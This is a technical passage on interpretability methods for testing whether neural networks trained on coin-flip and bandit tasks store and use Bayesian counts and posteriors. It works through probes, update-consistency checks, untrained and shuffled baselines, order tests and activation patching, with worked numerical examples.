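Suppose the probes return 2.8 heads and 1.1 tails when the true counts are 3 and 1. Under a flat prior, the decoded posterior is Beta(3.8, 2.1), with a mean of 0.644 and a standard deviation of 0.182. The exact values are 0.667 and 0.178. Rounding the decoded counts to whole numbers would hide this error, so the tester should compare them unrounded. A probe may also return a slightly negative count, but the posterior is still valid if both parameters are positive after adding the prior.

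Step 4 has to compare whole distributions because different posteriors can have the same mean. If the probes return (1, 0) when the true counts are (3, 1), the decoded and exact posteriors have equal means, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior to the decoded one is 0.12. If the probes miss a single head and return (2, 1), the mean changes, but the divergence is only 0.06.

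Held-out episodes also start with many of the same sequences as the episodes used to fit the probe. There are only 16 possible sequences of four flips, and a few hundred episodes will contain all of them. A network with fixed weights reaches the same memory state every time it sees the same sequence, so a flexible probe could memorize the early states. It is safer to hold out every episode that starts with certain sequences, or to leave whole cells of the lattice out of the fit.

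For a bandit, the tester repeats steps 1 to 4 for each arm, using that arm's own prior. The network doesn't output a reward probability for step 5, so the tester uses the decoded parameters in the recursion to calculate the value of pulling each arm, then checks whether the network chooses the arm with the higher value. Disagreements matter only when the two values clearly differ.

### Locating a disagreement

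The next table shows four results that a tester might get at (3, 1), where the exact mean under a flat prior is 0.667.

| Decoded counts | Decoded mean | Network's prediction | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.500 | 0.667 | the probe |
| (2, 1) | 0.600 | 0.600 | the memory, which has lost a head |
| (3, 1) | 0.667 | 0.700 | the prior, if one other prior fits the predictions in all states |
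| (3, 1) | 0.667 | 0.600 | the network's readout, if no single prior fits |

In the first row the network predicts correctly, so it must have the information somewhere, perhaps in another layer or in other coordinates. The second row can miss consistent miscounting. If every head adds 0.9 to a stored tally, a probe fitted to the true counts will rescale the tally and return the right number. When all three means differ, comparing individual episodes can help. If the probe reads too few heads in the same episodes where the network predicts too low, the memory is probably at fault.

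The tester can estimate the network's prior without a probe. A network with a Beta(a, b) prior predicts q = (h + a)/(n + a + b) after h heads in n flips, which rearranges to

qn − h = a − (a + b)q.

The left-hand side plotted against q is a straight line with intercept a and slope −(a + b). For example, if a network predicts 0.75 after one head and 0.70 after three heads and a tail, the left-hand side equals −0.25 and −0.20. The line through these points has intercept 1/2 and slope −1, so the prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2). The left-hand side multiplies errors in q by n, so early predictions are the most useful.

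If the points do not lie on a line, the network may have learned a prior outside the Beta family. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* describes a transformer trained only on a limited set of urns, drawn from a flat prior, that hold balls of 12 colours. With eight urns, the transformer's implied prior matched those urns instead of the flat prior. With more urns, its posterior moved towards the flat-prior posterior. With 32, it first approximated the flat-prior posterior, then specialized to the 32 urns later in training. The right prior to add in step 3 can therefore depend on how many different tasks the network was trained on and when in training the tester examines it.

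### Updating before or after the conversion

A decoded posterior should also change correctly when a new flip arrives. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, made this a condition for reading any system's states as beliefs. Their interpretation map assigns a probability distribution ψ to each state y. If an observation s moves the system from y to y′, the map is consistent when

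ψ(θ | y) × P(s | θ) = P(s | y) × ψ(θ | y′),

where P(s | y) is the probability of s averaged over ψ(θ | y). This is Bayes' rule with the old state's distribution as the prior and the new state's distribution as the posterior.

For a counter at (3, 1) with a flat prior, ψ(θ | y) is Beta(4, 2), or 20θ³(1 − θ). The probability of a head is θ given the bias, and 2/3 averaged over this posterior. Adding 1 to the heads count gives Beta(5, 2), or 30θ⁴(1 − θ). Both sides of the equation are then 20θ⁴(1 − θ), so updating the count and then converting it to a posterior gives the same result as converting first and then applying Bayes' rule.

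In a network, this requires each flip of heads to raise the decoded number of heads by 1 and leave the decoded number of tails unchanged, in every cell of the lattice. For a linear probe with weights w, the change in the decoded count is w·(m′ − m), where m and m′ are the memory states before and after the flip. The tester should average this change separately for each cell, because a probe can have a high overall score and still make large errors in some cells. For the GRU unit that holds 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n heads, a linear probe has an R² of 0.93, but its decoded count rises by 2.2 for the first head and by 0.3 for the twentieth.

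An accurate probe passes this test automatically on ordinary episodes, as with the increments that Chlon and colleagues measured. In a more demanding version, the experimenter edits the memory so that it decodes to different counts, feeds the network another head and checks whether the decoded state again moves by one head. This tests the network's update rule in states that its inputs did not produce.

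Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, express the same requirement without probabilities. A map f between two systems that receive the same inputs must satisfy f(update(x, i)) = update′(f(x), i) for every state x and input i. If the map also reaches every state and input of the simpler system, they call that system a model of the other. They also describe a trivial case, in which a system consists of two parts that do not interact and the map copies one of them. Similarly, a network could keep perfect counts in units that do not affect the rest of the network. It would pass the update test even though its predictions did not use the counts.

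The update test also cannot distinguish between priors. Any prior multiplied by θ^h (1 − θ)^t appears on both sides of the consistency equation, so correctly updated counts are consistent with every prior.

### How errors travel

One extra head raises the posterior mean m by (1 − m)/(N + 1), where N is the sum of the two Beta parameters, and one extra tail lowers it by m/(N + 1). A miscount therefore matters less late in an episode, when N is larger. The table gives the results under a flat prior, and its last two columns show what happens when a tester works back from probabilities to counts.

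| True counts | Mean | With one extra head | With one extra tail | Error in heads if the mean is off by 0.01 | Beta total implied if the next prediction is off by ±0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.03 | 2.8 to 3.3 (true value 3) |
| (3, 1) | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.571 | 0.06 | 5.3 to 6.8 (true value 6) |
| (15, 5) | 0.727 | 0.739 | 0.696 | 0.22 | 15 to 39 (true value 22) |

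An extra head moves the mean by 0.083 at (1, 0) but by only 0.012 at (15, 5). If the tester knows the total exactly, the number of heads is mN − 1, so any error in the mean is multiplied by N. The last column instead uses an N calculated from the current prediction and the one after another head. At (15, 5) these predictions are 0.727 and 0.739, so an error of 0.005 is almost half the difference between them.

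A tester who wants the posterior should therefore decode the counts and, where possible, compute the posterior from them. However, late miscounts barely change the posterior mean, so a tester who wants to know how accurately the network counts should report errors in heads and tails as well as in probabilities.

### Mutual information between memory and posterior

Mutual information does not depend on the choice of coordinates. *Estimating Mutual Information* gives a short proof that smooth invertible maps leave it unchanged. Changing variables multiplies the joint density and the product of the separate densities by the same factors, which cancel in the ratio that defines mutual information. For a coin, the reason is even simpler, because going from counts to mean and total only relabels the cells of the lattice.

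If the memory determines the posterior completely, the mutual information between them reaches its maximum, the posterior's entropy, which measures how many distinct posteriors occur and how evenly. Lambrechts and colleagues could check this limit in a maze where an early signal shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor. With a corridor of length 50, the exact posterior always puts all its probability on one of 102 states. The optimal agent visits these equally often, so the entropy is log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. With a corridor of length 100, they reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits.

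The same limit is easy to compute for coins. If the tester samples every step from 0 to 20 flips equally often under a flat prior, the posterior has an entropy of 7.51 bits. A memory that held only the current prediction would share 6.37 bits with the posterior, since several posteriors have the same mean. The comparison is useless at a single step, because the number of heads and the mean determine each other. After 20 flips, for example, the posterior and the prediction both have an entropy of 4.39 bits.

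The difference between 7.51 and 6.37 bits is small enough for estimation errors to matter. Lambrechts and colleagues used an estimator that trains a second network to distinguish true pairs of memory state and posterior from shuffled pairs. The second network's performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so a low value may mean only that this network trained badly. Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*, note that no estimator can be good for all distributions and offer a way to check one common estimator for bias. With coins, the tester can instead train a classifier to identify the lattice cell from the memory. The posterior's entropy minus the classifier's average log-loss, both in bits, is also a lower bound on the mutual information.

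Raw mutual information values are hard to compare across variables. When Lambrechts and colleagues added four irrelevant variables to the maze, the memory still had higher mutual information with them than with the relevant ones after training, because the irrelevant variables had more entropy. In a bandit, an arm the agent pulls frequently has more possible posteriors than one it rarely pulls, so each value should be divided by its own maximum.

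Even the maximum value does not show that the memory is organized around the posterior, because a network that stored every sequence separately would also share all 7.51 bits with the posterior.

### Recovering the posterior from predictions alone

Predictive Monte Carlo recovers a network's implied posterior without examining its memory. The method comes from Bayesian statistics, and *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* applies it to transformers. For a coin predictor it works as follows:

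1. Give the network a sequence of flips.
2. Draw the next flip at random using the network's own predicted probability, and feed the result back as an observation.
3. Repeat this for many flips, then record the proportion of heads in the whole sequence.
4. Start again from the same initial sequence and repeat. The distribution of the recorded proportions approximates the implied posterior.

De Finetti's theorem justifies this. If a predictor assigns the same probability to every reordering of a sequence, for sequences of any length, its predictions match those of a Bayesian who believes the sequence comes from a coin with an unknown fixed bias. The long-run proportion of heads in a generated sequence is then a draw from that Bayesian's belief about the bias. Early generated flips shift later predictions, so different runs settle at different proportions. Starting from an empty sequence gives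 the implied prior.

In the coin experiment, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 511 flips under a flat prior. In one test, they gave it 5 ones and 27 zeros, for which the exact posterior is Beta(6, 28), and generated 1,000 continuations of 450 flips each. The resulting distribution was close to the exact posterior, and the implied prior was close to the flat prior.

This test is stronger than comparing a single prediction, because different posteriors can have the same mean. Unlike the formula for N from two predictions, it does not assume that the posterior is a Beta distribution. If the result agrees with the posterior decoded from the memory, the decoded uncertainty matches the uncertainty that the network's behaviour implies.

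The method is harder to apply to recurrent agents trained on short episodes. Running an agent for 450 flips after training it on 20 would mostly test how it behaves far outside its training, although Mikulik and colleagues found that their networks still worked at 30 steps. A tester can instead stop at 20 flips and compare the agent with an exact Bayesian predictor run for the same number of flips. From (3, 1), the exact predictor generates an average of 10.7 heads in the next 16 flips, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The standard deviation would be 4.1 for a predictor with the same mean but the broader posterior Beta(2, 1), and 1.9 for one that was certain the bias was 2/3.

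A trained network may also violate the theorem's conditions. These conditions imply an easily checked property, that the current prediction equals the average of the two possible next predictions, weighted by their probabilities. At (3, 1) this holds for the exact predictor, since 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* relies on agreement with known posteriors rather than verifying the conditions for its networks. This is reasonable for coins, but in a regression task with unfamiliar inputs, the recovered posterior matched neither reference posterior, and the researchers could not tell whether the network or the method was responsible.

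This method does not work directly on a standard bandit agent, which outputs actions instead of reward probabilities. It could work on agents that also learn to predict rewards, such as the predictive agents of Kuo and colleagues.

### Do the counts amount to a posterior?

When the prior is fixed, there is a strong case that an agent that stores counts has a posterior. The counts and the posterior determine each other, a new flip changes both in corresponding ways, and both give the same predictions. Ordinary Bayesian software that uses a conjugate prior also only has to store and update the distribution's parameters, as Virgo and colleagues point out. The exact agent of Mikulik and colleagues stores two numbers and never computes a density, but few people would say that it lacks a posterior.

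With a trained network, unlike that program, the tester has to fit the map from memory to counts, and a powerful enough map can supply a computation that the network lacks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They study causal abstraction, in which researchers map a network's activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm and check that changing either has corresponding effects. If the map can be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations. In their experiments, flexible maps perfectly aligned randomly initialized language models with an algorithm for a grammatical task that the models could not perform. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough.

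Their proof does not cover linear maps, but these can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers are looking for. More flexible maps increase the risk. In one test, such a map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

A linear probe can do the counting itself. Suppose a network stores each coin flip in its own unit, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails or an unused unit. A probe that adds up the units returns the exact number of heads, and each new head raises that number by 1. The network passes the decoding and update tests, even though its memory is a list of flips. Whether the network itself uses the total depends on its readout. If the readout also adds up the units, the counts are part of the network's computation, although its memory holds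 more than it needs.

A convincing claim therefore needs three things. First, the map should be fixed and simple, with one linear map for all steps followed by arithmetic with no fitted coefficients. This rules out a map that merely looks up the counts for each history. Second, the updates should agree throughout the lattice, preferably in edited states too. Third, the network's readout must use the counts, since they could be accurate and still have no effect on the output. Changing (3, 1) to (4, 1) in the memory should move the prediction from 2/3 to 5/7.

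A separate objection is that the tester adds the prior from outside. Virgo and colleagues show that this affects more than the two numbers in step 3. They describe a machine that counts two kinds of observation and give it two consistent interpretations. In one, the machine learns the bias of a coin that could have any bias. In the other, it uses only the difference between the counts to decide between two coins with biases of 0.75 and 0.25. They conclude that a machine's internal dynamics alone cannot determine which interpretation is correct.

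Unlike their machine, a coin predictor has an output. A network with a flat prior predicts 0.667 both after one head and after three heads and a tail. A network whose prior included only the two coins would predict 0.625 and 0.70. Multiplying a network's first k predictions along a run of heads gives its probability of k heads in a row. For a Bayesian predictor, this is the average of θ^k over the prior, which is 1/(k + 1) if the prior is flat. Twenty such averages do not determine the prior completely, but two priors that share all of them give the same predictions for the whole 20-flip episode. The tester can therefore estimate the prior from the network's behaviour as closely as the task allows, without relying on the training distribution.

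The tester can calculate some properties of the posterior that the network doesn't need. The network's prediction depends on the mean, and the size of its next update depends on the total count. At counts of (3, 1), the posterior Beta(4, 2) also gives an 8% probability that the coin's bias exceeds 0.9. The counts and the prior determine this probability, but the network never has to compute it to predict coin flips.

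## Ruling out counts that are decodable but not learned or used

A probe can recover counts from an untrained recurrent network, because even with random weights the memory state retains information about earlier coin flips. Accurate decoding is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to store counts, and no evidence that its predictions depend on them.

### Counts in an untrained network

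Consider a single unit that halves its old value at each step and adds the new flip x, which is 1 for heads and −1 for tails:

mₜ = 0.5 × mₜ₋₁ + xₜ.

The unit's value is 0.75 after heads-tails-heads, 1.25 after tails-heads-heads and −0.25 after heads-heads-tails. No two histories of any length give the same value, so the value determines the whole history, including the counts, even though the unit has learned nothing about coins.

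In bandit tasks, untrained agents already had low state errors, often not significantly different from those of trained agents. Mikulik and colleagues call this the reservoir effect, after a method in which researchers leave a network's recurrent weights random and train only the readout. They suggest that a large random network sends each history along its own path through memory space, in effect memorizing its inputs, so a flexible map can convert that history to the Bayesian state.

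The share of variance in the leading components is no better a sign of learning. For the coin with a flat prior, the first two principal components explained 98% of the memory's variance before training and 94% after it. In the Bernoulli bandit with flat priors, the first four explained 97% before and 96% after. Because the untrained networks were at least as concentrated, the trained values alone don't show that training compressed the memory to the dimensions of the posterior.

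Kuo and colleagues found the same effect in their bandit agents. Before training, their simulation-test errors were high, including those of the narrow bottleneck layer, except for the state error from the recurrent layer to the Bayesian state. They conclude that decoding alone does not establish that two representations are equivalent.

A linear probe can also score well on a fading memory that retains almost nothing about the early flips. This is because, under a flat prior, recent flips are evidence about the coin's bias, and the bias predicts the earlier flips. After 20 flips, a probe on the unit that halves its old value at each flip has an R² of 0.66 for the total number of heads, even though the last three flips account for seven eighths of the unit's total weight. If the unit keeps 0.9 of its old value instead of half, the R² is 0.97.

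Fair-coin flips remove this shortcut, because recent flips then carry no information about earlier ones. If the tester refits and scores the probe on such flips, the R² after 20 flips drops to 0.15 for the halving unit and 0.74 for the slower one. A unit that counts heads still gives an R² of 1. The agent needs no retraining for this test, since every sequence of fair-coin flips can also occur in the original task.

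### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues raised related concerns. One was not fully convinced by the structural comparison because the map between the two agents was itself a neural network with three hidden layers, so the good match might have come from the map. The reviewer suggested running the same analysis on a third agent that sees only the last few observations, for example three. If that agent also matched the Bayesian one, the analysis could not distinguish a full memory from a short one.

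On a simpler test, decoding the number of heads after 20 coin flips, an agent that remembers only the last three flips would get an R² of 0.66, the same as the halving unit. A trained network should do clearly better than this before the tester concludes that it stores counts.

The published appendix includes agents with a limited window, but it only compares their performance with that of the LSTM agents and does not apply the simulation test to them. In the dice tasks and the normal task with high precision, a window as long as the episode restored nearly all of the LSTM's performance. In some other tasks, performance levelled off below the LSTM's however long the window was. These results show that the tasks require memory, but not how well a flexible map could match a short memory to the Bayesian state. The reviewer still considered the concerns answered after the authors' reply and raised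 the score to 7.

Another reviewer welcomed the comparison with untrained networks but wanted more baselines, and asked whether the results would change if the optimal agent generated the bandit episodes. The choice of agent matters because its pulls determine which counts occur. If an agent soon settles on one arm, its recent pulls predict the totals well, so even a memory that gradually loses older pulls may score highly. Kuo and colleagues later used episodes from the optimal agent, but that agent also settles on one arm. Assigning pulls at random would test the memory over a wider range of counts.

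Another reviewer asked which alternatives the experiments were meant to rule out, and suggested that differences in representation might affect behaviour outside the training tasks. Each control below addresses a specific alternative.

### Baselines for the probe

The untrained baseline uses the same architecture with its initial random weights. The tester feeds it the same episodes, fits the same kind of probe and repeats this for several random initializations. In a bandit, both networks must receive the same pulls and rewards. Mikulik and colleagues ensured this by using episodes from the trained agent even when they analysed untrained agents.

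If the trained network scores well above the untrained baseline, training has made the counts easier to decode. If the scores are equal, decoding gives no evidence of learning, but the trained network may still use the counts. A linear probe is more likely to show a difference than a flexible map, which may extract the counts equally well from both networks.

Shuffled targets test whether the probe can memorize. The tester assigns each history a random count, uses the same count every time that history appears, and fits the probe to these counts. A linear probe on a memory of 64 numbers has 65 adjustable values, including its constant, while there are only 63 histories of up to five flips, including the empty one. If the memory states are varied enough, the probe can fit any 63 targets exactly. The same holds for a probe on the bandit agents' 512 numbers and all 341 histories of up to four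 pulls.

The false counts follow no pattern that extends to new histories, so a probe tested on whole held-out histories should fail on them but still recover the true counts.

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives a worked example of these controls in a different task. Zhang and Li trained networks to track the cumulative result of a sequence of operations, such as rearrangements of a few objects. Many of the transformers learned only to identify a class of possible results, and spread their predictions almost evenly over its members.

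To see whether the activations contained more information than the outputs, Zhang and Li fitted one linear probe for the class and another for the member within the class. They fitted these probes on 1,638 sequences and tested them on 410 others, and ran another probe on labels shuffled within each sequence. Each row of the table gives last-layer results averaged over three models.

| Members in each class | Class decoded correctly | Member decoded correctly | Chance level for the member |
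|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 99.9% | 24.85% | 25% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 12.60% | 12.5% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 8.24% | 8.33% |

The same comparison works for coins, with the counts as the class and the order of the flips as the member. Three heads and one tail can occur in four equally likely orders. A probe for the position of the tail should be right 25% of the time if the memory holds only the counts, but it can be right every time if the memory holds a list of flips. If the probe scored near 25% on a trained network and much higher on its untrained baseline, that would show that training had removed information about the order.

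A probe can score at chance even when the information is present. In another of Zhang and Li's models, a linear probe for a quantity that the network had learned scored 0.511, close to chance. The network represented that quantity as the product of two others, each of which a linear probe could read. The tester should therefore try a more flexible probe for order before concluding that the memory has discarded it.

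### The order test

A more direct test compares memory states without fitting a probe. The tester feeds the network heads-tails-heads, resets it, feeds it tails-heads-heads and measures the distance between the two final memory states. The distance is zero for an exact counter. Mikulik and colleagues suspected that their trained networks represent these two sequences differently, perhaps because the networks have not fully learned exchangeability.

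Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts and the same last input. Heads-heads-tails also has the same counts, but it ends in tails, and a recurrent network's activations often strongly reflect the latest input. A tester who included it could mistake a brief response to that input for a lasting memory of the order.

A suitable scale for this distance is the distance between two states whose counts differ by a single flip, such as the states after tails-heads-heads and heads-heads-heads. The table gives both distances for three simple memories.

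| Memory | Same counts: HTH and THH | Different counts: THH and HHH | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter of heads | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit that keeps 0.9 of its value | 0.18 | 1.62 | 0.11 |
| Unit that keeps half of its value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The halving unit's state differs as much between two orders of the same flips as it does between different counts. The slower unit is much closer to a counter, which is why its R² was so high.

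The tester can then append the same flips to both histories and measure the distances again. Five more flips shrink every distance in the halving unit by a factor of 32, whether or not the counts were equal, while a counter preserves a difference of one head. In a trained network, differences due to order may fade over a few steps while differences due to counts last. This would suggest that the network has learned to accumulate counts and also keeps some information about recent flips.

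Across a set of episodes, the tester can calculate the share of the memory's variance that the counts explain at a given step. This share is 100% for an exact counter and, under a flat prior, 37% for a memory that stores each of 20 flips in its own unit. The tester should also report the share for the untrained network, because large but uninformative responses to the latest flip can dominate the variance in either network.

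Zhang and Li tested whether input order affected their networks' outputs. They randomly reordered the inputs seen so far and measured the change in the predicted distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At positions beyond those the models tracked exactly, the average change in 28 transformers was between 0.001 and 0.016 bits. To confirm that the test worked, they also ran it with the order unchanged and at early positions, where the models responded to order.

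For a coin predictor, the output test mainly checks how close the predictions are to optimal. To tell whether the network distinguishes different orders of the same flips, we have to measure the distance between its memory states.

### Testing for the posterior and the inputs together

*When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) develops the functional information bottleneck, a general test for detecting networks that keep their inputs instead of computing a posterior. The test grew out of a problem with an earlier transfer experiment. In that experiment, researchers trained a network to estimate a stimulus from two noisy cues, then froze it and connected its hidden layer to a larger network that also received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, which seemed to show that the hidden layer represented the uncertainty about the first two.

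Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a hidden layer that only copied the two cues would allow the same performance, because the larger network could do all the inference itself. They use the term "readout fallacy" for concluding that activations represent the posterior because a decoder can compute it from them. The raw inputs always determine the posterior, so a strong enough decoder can recover it from any layer that preserves those inputs.

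They therefore require a layer to be minimal as well as sufficient. Instead of estimating mutual information, they fit two probes to the frozen network:

- The posterior probe predicts the exact posterior, divided into 209 to 300 bins depending on the task. It has 512 hidden units and a softmax output, and its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A low loss means that the layer contains the posterior.
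- The input probe tries to reconstruct the network's inputs from the same activations. It is also nonlinear. A high loss means that the layer has discarded information about the inputs.

A second probe, which is linear with a softmax output, tests whether the posterior is available in a simple form. Two artificial layers serve as reference points. The "copycat" layer copies the inputs, and the probabilistic layer is built to encode the log of the exact posterior linearly. If a network computes a posterior, its results on both probes should be similar to the probabilistic layer's.

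Two of the tasks were static. In cue combination, two groups of 50 simulated neurons responded to one stimulus, and the network had to estimate it. In coordinate transformation, each group responded to its own stimulus, and the network had to estimate their sum. The strength of each group's response varied from trial to trial, and so did the reliability of the cues as a result. The networks had one hidden layer of 200 units and learned from the squared error of their estimates.

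The estimates were close to optimal and the posterior was reasonably decodable, but the input probe could also reconstruct the inputs from the networks about as well as from the copycat layer. The networks had reformatted the inputs without discarding much of them. In coordinate transformation, the trained networks' posterior was in a more linear form than the copycat's. But the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes did not differ significantly from the gap in untrained networks, so training could not account for the more linear form.

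The third task is closer to the coin. A hidden quantity z drifted over 40 steps, and a recurrent network received a noisy measurement of it at each step:

zₜ = 0.75 × zₜ₋₁ + noise with variance 0.5.

The variance of the measurement noise was fixed within a sequence but took one of five values between 0.25 and 1.25, and the network was not told which. The optimal method is a Kalman filter averaged over the possible noise levels. The filter updates an estimate of z and its uncertainty with each measurement. The network was a GRU with 13 units. For this task, separate input probes tested for the measurement from 0, 1, 2, 4 or 7 steps earlier, and the copycat held the last 13 measurements.

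The GRUs estimated z accurately. They discarded some information about their inputs, especially older ones, but less than the optimal filter does. Their posterior was much harder to decode than that of either artificial layer, and it became harder to decode over training, while the inputs became easier to recover. Cutting the GRU to five units did not produce a compact posterior either. Kalburge and Lengyel conclude that training for accurate estimates does not generally lead networks to represent posteriors.

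This is evidence against assuming that a nearly optimal recurrent network must hold a clean posterior, but the result does not apply directly to coins. The squared error measures only the accuracy of the mean, and a network can do well on the Kalman task while tracking little about uncertainty. When the noise level is known, the optimal filter's weight on a new measurement soon settles at a constant, between 0.38 and 0.71 for the noise levels used. In the coin task, the weight on a new flip falls from 1/3 at the first flip to 1/22 at the twentieth. A network that used a constant weight would predict poorly either early or late in the episode, so good predictions in the coin task depend more on tracking the amount of evidence.

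Minimality is also a stricter requirement than some claims need. Kalburge and Lengyel distinguish a strong representation, which has irreversibly discarded the irrelevant information, from a weak one, which keeps it but makes the posterior available in a simple linear part of the activity. A memory that holds exact counts in two units and the last few flips in others would fail the strong test, but it could pass the weak one, and the network might rely entirely on the two counting units. A tester needs the strong test to claim that training removed everything except the counts. The weaker claim that the network stores and uses counts requires an intervention instead.

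### Replacing the memory

Activation patching can show whether the predictions depend on the counts. The tester runs the network on two histories with different counts, copies part of the memory state from the first run into the second, and then continues the second episode.

Suppose the recipient has seen three heads and one tail, and the donor one head and three tails. Under a flat prior, the recipient's predicted probability of heads is 2/3, and after the replacement it should be 1/3. If the next flip is heads, the prediction should then be 3/7, which matches counts of (2, 3), rather than 5/7, which matches (4, 1). It is important to follow the episode for several flips because a patch might change the immediate output without changing the state that the network updates.

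Replacing the whole memory state proves nothing, however, because the recipient must then behave exactly as the donor would. It is still a useful check of the tester's code. The informative test replaces only the part of the memory that is supposed to hold the counts:

m′ = m + P(m_donor − m),

where P keeps only the component of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace. The rest of the memory stays as it was in the recipient.

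A donor with a single head provides a stricter test, because only the later updates should change.

| Donor's counts | Next prediction | After one more head | After one more tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement: recipient's (3, 1) | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.571 |
| (1, 3) | 0.333 | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| (1, 0) | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

If the (1, 3) donor changes the predictions correctly but the (1, 0) donor has no effect, the subspace probably carries the current prediction but not the total count, which may lie elsewhere in the memory. Foucault and colleagues intervened on the decoded precision of a GRU in a similar way to the second replacement.

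For a bandit agent, the tester replaces the counts of one arm. Suppose that one pull remains, arm A has three successes and one failure, and arm B has one of each. Under flat priors, the agent should choose A, because A's posterior mean is 2/3 and B's is 1/2. If the tester changes A's counts to one success and three failures, the agent should choose B, and B's decoded counts should not change.

### Choosing the subspace

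Patching memory along a successful probe's weights can change more than the count. Suppose one unit holds the number of heads plus an unrelated quantity u, and a second unit holds u alone. A probe recovers the number of heads exactly by subtracting the second unit from the first. Moving the memory along the probe's weights, by +0.5 in the first unit and −0.5 in the second, raises the decoded count by 1 but also lowers u by 0.5. Observing another head would change only the first unit. If the output depends on u, the edit will therefore disturb the output for a reason unrelated to the count.

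An alternative is to average the memory states for each pair of counts and find the directions in which these averages differ. Zhang and Li did this with three LSTMs and three GRUs that tracked rearrangements of five objects. At the stage of training they examined, the networks had learned where two particular objects were but not the full arrangement, which gave 20 possible classes. The class averages varied mainly along three directions in four of the networks and along seven in the other two.

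Zhang and Li replaced these components in one layer with the donor's halfway through a sequence of 100 inputs, then continued with the recipient's remaining 50 inputs. The networks' predictions followed the donor's class, as updated by those inputs, in 90.0% to 99.9% of cases. Replacing the layer's whole state raised this rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. When they replaced everything except these components, the predictions stayed with the recipient's class in 89.1% to 99.9% of cases.

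This is strong evidence of use, because the chosen components were enough to transfer the class and the rest of the layer had little effect on it. The test also followed the state through 50 updates, so the components had to work as part of the network's own update rule. The proposed test on coins can follow the same design closely, with pairs of counts in place of the 20 classes.

Several of Zhang and Li's controls also carry over. Replacing a state with itself left the outputs unchanged. Replacing it with random values of the same overall size, or with the donor's values in shuffled positions, gave 4% to 6.5% agreement with the donor's class, close to the 5% expected by chance. In the two networks with seven directions, they also split the subspace into parts of three and four dimensions. Patching either part alone gave at most 21% agreement, but patching both together gave more than 99%.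 A tester who patched only the first three directions would have concluded that the network barely used them.

They also compared two kinds of linear classifier for the class. Both decoded the class accurately, but only the one fitted to the original activations gave directions that transferred it when patched. The other was fitted after rescaling every unit to the same variance, which can favour units that barely vary and have little effect on the output. Testers often standardize activations before fitting a probe, so they should check by patching that the network uses the directions the probe finds.

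### Patching counts in language models

Chlon and colleagues used probes to decode counts almost perfectly from two language models, and they also patched the activations. They report restoration scores of 0.88 and 0.85 for the subspace they had learned, and near zero for random subspaces. Restoration is normally the fraction of the difference between two runs' outputs that a patch recovers. The scores suggest that the models' predictions depended substantially on the patched activations, which the probes alone could not show.

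This result is less automatic in a transformer than it is when a recurrent network's full state is replaced, because the transformer's later computations can still attend to the original flips. But outperforming random subspaces is easy. A random two-dimensional subspace of a 64-number memory contains on average only 3% of the squared difference between two states, and a far smaller share in a layer with thousands of activations, so patching it changes very little, whatever the network uses. A harder control is a subspace that contains as much of the difference between the runs as the tested subspace but encodes something else, such as the latest flip.

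A model's behaviour also need not improve when its beliefs can be decoded more accurately. In probes of models after Bayesian fine-tuning, reported in October 2026, behaviour tracked how accurately policies could be decoded, but not how accurately beliefs could be. A tester can look for the same pattern in a bandit agent by saving the network at several points in training and probing each version for the counts and the next choice. If reward improves while the accuracy of the decoded counts stays flat, training may have improved how the network uses its memory rather than the memory itself. Patching at the same points in training could test this.

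### Failures and checks

The table matches each way in which decodable counts can mislead with the result that reveals it and the check to run.

| Failure | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights already preserve the history | An untrained network gives nearly the same probe score | Fit the same probe to several untrained networks |
| Recent flips stand in for the total | The score drops on fair-coin flips | Refit and score on fair-coin flips; compare with a memory of the last three |
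| The probe memorizes histories | It fits random counts, or fails on histories it has not seen | Shuffled targets and held-out histories |
| The map does the counting | The score is just as high for a memory that copies the inputs | A simple map, a copycat baseline and an input probe |
| The memory keeps the order as well as the counts | HTH and THH lead to clearly different states, or the position of a tail is decodable above chance | The order test, repeated after further identical flips |
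| The counts have no effect on the output | Replacing (3, 1) with (1, 3) in the count subspace leaves the prediction at 2/3 | Patch the count subspace and follow the next updates |
| The subspace carries the prediction but not the amount of evidence | Replacing (3, 1) with (1, 0) leaves the later updates unchanged | Patch between states with equal means and different totals |
| The patch works by disturbing something else | Patches that leave the counts alone change the output as much | Self-replacement, replacement of the remaining components, and a control subspace of similar variance |

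## Tasks in which the memory should hold something other than counts

The memory should hold counts when a coin has a fixed, unknown bias, because the order of the flips does not matter and the bias could take any value. If the bias can change, counts are not enough. If only a few biases are possible, a shorter summary may be sufficient. A bandit agent trained only on reward may also need less than the full posterior.

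### Three kinds of data

Zhang and colleagues probed transformers trained on coin flips and other repeated draws. Their theory of what such a network should represent covers three kinds of data.

| Data | Sufficient summary | Update after a new observation |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable observations, such as flips of one coin | a sufficient statistic, such as counts | add the observation's contribution |
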